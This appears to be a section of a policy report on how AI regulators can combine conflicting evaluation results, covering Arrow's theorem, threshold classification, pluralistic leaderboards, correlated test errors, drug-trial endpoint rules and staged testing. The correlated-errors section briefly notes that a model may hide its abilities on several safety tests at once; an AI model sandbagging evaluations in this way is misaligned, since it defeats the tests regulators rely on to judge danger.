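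Real tests may also never produce the combinations of rankings that cause trouble. Suppose the models can be lined up, say from smallest to largest, so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of measures, majority rule then always gives a coherent ranking and meets all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain. Gordienko and colleagues tested for this pattern and two similar ones in 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one pattern held in all 57 subjects. A regulator could run the same check, but would have to repeat it whenever a new model came out.

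### Classification instead of ranking

A regulator often needs to know only whether a rule covers a model, not the model's exact rank. If the regulator judges each model against fixed pass marks, the results can't form cycles, and a new release can't change the verdict on an older model. Arrow's theorem therefore isn't much of an obstacle for rules of this kind.

Some laws do compare models with each other, as the EU's does when it refers to "the most advanced" ones. But the regulator may still need only a group of models rather than a single best one. *Beyond Arrow* recommends checking whether one model beats all the others and, if none does, taking the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. In the circle above, that group is A, B and C, so a law could cover all three.

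The researchers tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, an online collection used in machine-learning research. Majority rule gave a coherent ranking on 40 of them. On another 21, there was no coherent ranking, but one model still beat all the others. On 18 of the remaining 19, the models could be narrowed to a shortlist.

But a regulator who only classifies models still has to choose a rule. Suppose three models take three safety tests, each with a pass mark of 70:

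| Model | Scores | Average of at least 70 | Pass all | Pass any | Verdict only if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95, 85, 60 | Pass | Fail | Pass | None |
| B | 72, 71, 74 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| C | 90, 60, 55 | Fail | Fail | Pass | None |

("Fail any", under which one failed test is enough to fail the model, is the same rule as "pass all".)

An average lets a strength make up for a weakness, as rubric points do. That is reasonable for a writing assistant, but not if the test Model A failed was about biological weapons. When the tests cover separate dangers, a safety rule should normally require a pass on each, as China's standard does.

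These labels assume that models are permitted if they pass. Under the EU's rule on high-impact capabilities, reaching the threshold triggers extra duties, so a rule that applied only to models above every threshold would be the lenient one.

Requiring all protocols to agree can leave very few comparisons on which to base a decision. The eight frontier models form 28 pairs, and only one pair, Gemini 4 Neon above Claude Fable 5.1, is in the same order on Arena and all four DAYJOB boards. Two more pairs would qualify if ties on Arena didn't count as disagreement.

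### Leaderboards for users who disagree

When the protocol is a vote, people may disagree because they want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to represent these different preferences. Suppose 60% of users rank six models A-B-C-D-E-F and 40% rank them in the opposite order. Arena's method would put A, B and C on top. If users try only the top three, the smaller group sees only the three models it likes least.

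The paper also constructs a population in which every pair of models gets the same votes as before, but everyone's favourite is A, B or C. The same top three would suit that population very well. Bradley–Terry gives both populations the same ranking because it uses only the total votes for each pair.

The proposed guarantee is called local stability. For a list W of the top k models, it requires that

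$$\Pr(\text{a user prefers } a \text{ to every model in } W) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

for every model a that isn't on the list. For a top three, the limit is one third. The list A, B, C fails, because 40% of users prefer F to all three. The list A, B, F passes, because it includes everyone's favourite. A full ranking has to meet the condition at every length, from the top one to the whole list.

The algorithm builds a shortlist in rounds:

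1. It draws users at random and asks each of them to compare several pairs of models.
2. From their answers, it constructs a lottery over small sets of models, designed so that few users would prefer any one missing model to the set drawn.
3. It picks the set from the lottery that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. Users count as satisfied if their favourite in the chosen set is at least as good, for them, as their favourite in a randomly drawn set at least about a quarter of the time.
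4. It sets the satisfied users aside and repeats the process for the rest, with a set about half the size.

The chosen sets together form the shortlist. To rank all the models, the method makes shortlists of one, two, four, eight and so on, and adds the new models from each to the ranking.

The proven result is weaker than the goal. It limits the share of dissatisfied users to about 16/k for a shortlist of k and, with the best settings, 64/k for the top k places of a ranking. Since no share can be above 100%, the proof gives no guarantee for a shortlist of 16 or fewer, or for the top 64 places of a ranking.

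The case for using the method therefore depends on simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues used real Arena votes to create 20 groups of simulated users, one for each of the largest prompt categories, and ranked 20 models. When users in the same group had very similar tastes, Arena's method violated the condition for the top four and the top five. With more varied tastes, it violated the condition only for the top five, and with very varied tastes it met the condition throughout. The new method met the condition every time. So did a simpler version that adds one model at a time, though it has no comparable proof.

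Based on the rankings in the paper's appendix, the missing model seems to have been an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025. It was sixth overall but first in two categories that made up 30% of users, which is above the limit for a top four (25%) and a top five (20%). But the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on the leaderboard, and many of these users would probably have been almost as happy with it. The guarantee depends only on the order of users' preferences, so it treats a slight preference the same as a strong one.

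The method also requires control over which models each person compares, so it can't use votes that Arena has already collected. In one run, the median simulated user made 24 comparisons, which is a lot to ask of a casual visitor. The method could suit a government agency that offers its staff a menu of models and can ask them to take part. It would be a poor basis for a safety rule, since users' preferences don't show whether a model is dangerous.

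### Wrongful passes and wrongful failures

When several tests are meant to measure the same thing, they may disagree because one of them is wrong. Suppose two tests check whether a model is safe. Each passes 10% of unsafe models and fails 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

Suppose two tests are each wrong 10% of the time, for safe and unsafe models alike, and their errors are independent. If a model has to pass both, an unsafe model gets through only if both tests are wrong, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. A safe model fails if either test is wrong, which happens 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the time. If passing either test is enough, an unsafe model gets through 19% of the time and a safe model fails 1% of the time.

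| Rule | Unsafe model passes | Safe model fails | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Pass both | 1% | 19% | 0% |
| Pass either | 19% | 1% | 0% |
| Verdict only if both agree | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Pass two out of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0% |

Under "pass both" and "pass either", the two error rates add up to 20%, the same as for a single test, so the second test only shifts errors from one kind to the other. Adding a third independent test and deciding by majority reduces both kinds of error.

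Errors usually aren't independent, though. Two tests may use the same AI judge, a developer may have trained on the answers to both, or a model may hide its abilities on both. If each test is wrong with probability p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With p at 10%, requiring both passes gives these results:

| Correlation of errors | Unsafe model passes | Safe model fails |
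|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many unsafe models get through as the simple calculation predicts. With a correlation of 1, the second test adds nothing. The error rates of the two-out-of-three rule also rise, from 2.8% to 6.4%, if all three tests share the same result half the time and are independent the other half.

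This is a reason to combine tests that work in different ways, even though Zhang and Hardt's results show that combining more diverse tests makes rankings less stable. The instability matters less if the regulator sets a separate pass mark for each test and never computes an overall ranking.

### Multiple endpoints in drug trials

Drug regulators have a similar problem when a clinical trial measures several outcomes, known as endpoints. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives US guidance on interpreting them, and EMA's *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* covers the topic for Europe.

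The usual standard limits the chance of wrongly concluding that a drug works to 2.5%, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. If a company could claim success on any one of four independent endpoints, each tested at that level, a useless drug would succeed about 9.6% of the time. Similarly, an official who can pick from several test suites is more likely to find a favourable one.

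The simplest correction is to divide the 2.5% by four and test each endpoint at 0.625%. This keeps the total chance of a false positive at or below 2.5%, even if the errors are correlated. An AI regulator who accepts a pass on any of several tests should likewise make each test harder to pass.

For some diseases, a drug must show an effect on each of two or more endpoints, which FDA calls co-primary endpoints. This raises the risk that a useful drug fails, for the same reason that requiring a model to pass both protocols fails more safe models. A drug company can compensate by recruiting more patients, and an AI tester can add more tasks, but more tasks won't correct a faulty answer key or judge.

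Sometimes it makes more sense to combine the criteria within each patient. FDA gives the example of a cell transplant for type 1 diabetes, where a patient counts as a success only if long-term blood sugar is normal and episodes of dangerously low blood sugar have stopped. The same idea would be useful for evaluating a medical chatbot. If 90% of its answers are accurate and 90% are safe, the share that are both could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. The regulator can't determine that share from two separate pass marks, so it should grade each answer on both criteria.

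The FDA also separates primary endpoints, which decide whether a trial has met its objectives, from secondary ones. An AI regulator could name one protocol as decisive in advance and publish the results of the others as background. The decisive protocol would be a dictator in Arrow's sense, but the regulator would have chosen it openly and for a stated reason.

The comparison with medicine is limited because statisticians can calculate the error rate of a randomised trial, but nobody knows how often an AI safety test is wrong. There is rarely an independent way to find out which models are dangerous. The 10% error rate in the tables is an illustration, and the real rate could be much higher.

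### Staged testing

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) takes the tiers that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for capability tests and extends them to safety tests. Both papers were written for the Joint Research Centre.

In the first stage, all general-purpose models would take inexpensive tests of general ability, manipulation and loss of control (the risk that people can no longer oversee or stop a model). A model would move to the second stage if it showed high ability, raised a red flag or was meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis. There it would take more expensive tests for specific dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Other models would normally be exempt from further testing.

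Vanschoren also recommends a "dual trigger" of high capabilities and harmful tendencies for classifying a model as a systemic risk, but doesn't make clear whether a model would need both or only one. With the error rates above, requiring both would miss 19% of the risky models, and requiring only one would miss 1%. High-impact capabilities are sufficient under the AI Act, so requiring both would narrow the law.

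A cheap first stage can also cause the regulator to miss more dangerous models. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and both stages have the 10% error rates used above. The first stage sends nine dangerous models and nine harmless ones to the second, so the regulator runs 18 expensive tests instead of 100. But either stage can now miss a dangerous model, so the share missed rises from 10% to 19%.

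An oversensitive first stage would be safer. If it missed only 1% of dangerous models but flagged 40% of harmless ones, the regulator would run about 46 expensive tests, and 10.9% of dangerous models would go undetected. That is almost as good as running the expensive test on every model, for less than half the cost.

### Choosing a rule by the cost of its errors

Whether a safety rule should require both passes or accept either depends on how bad each error is and how common unsafe models are. Let d be the share of models that are unsafe, W the cost of a wrongful pass and F the cost of a wrongful failure. If the two tests are equally accurate in both directions, requiring both passes is better when

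$$dW > (1-d)F \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{W}{F} > \frac{1-d}{d}$$

If one model in ten is unsafe, the stricter rule is justified only if passing an unsafe model is more than nine times as bad as failing a safe one. The threshold rises to 99 times if one model in a hundred is unsafe. Correlated errors don't change these thresholds, but they reduce the benefit of choosing the right rule.

Wrongly releasing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon could easily do far more harm than wrongly withholding it, so the model should have to pass every relevant test. When the only consequence of a worrying result is a closer examination, a false alarm does little harm, and one such result should be enough. For an office assistant, wrongful approval and wrongful rejection both do fairly little harm and strengths can make up for weaknesses, so a weighted average is reasonable. A regulator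 should normally want several different protocols to agree before it imposes a large fine or withdraws a product that many people depend on.

If the regulator waits for two tests to agree about a model, it also has to decide whether the model stays on the market in the meantime. Leaving it on the market has the same effect as accepting a pass on either test, which lets through 19% of unsafe models. Keeping it off has the same effect as requiring a pass on both, which keeps out 19% of safe models.

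When two tests disagree, it would be better to settle the result with a third. If its errors are independent of the others', both error rates are 2.8%, the same as if every model took three tests and the majority decided. But only 18% of models would need the third test, so the regulator could use a slower and more careful one, such as a trial with users.
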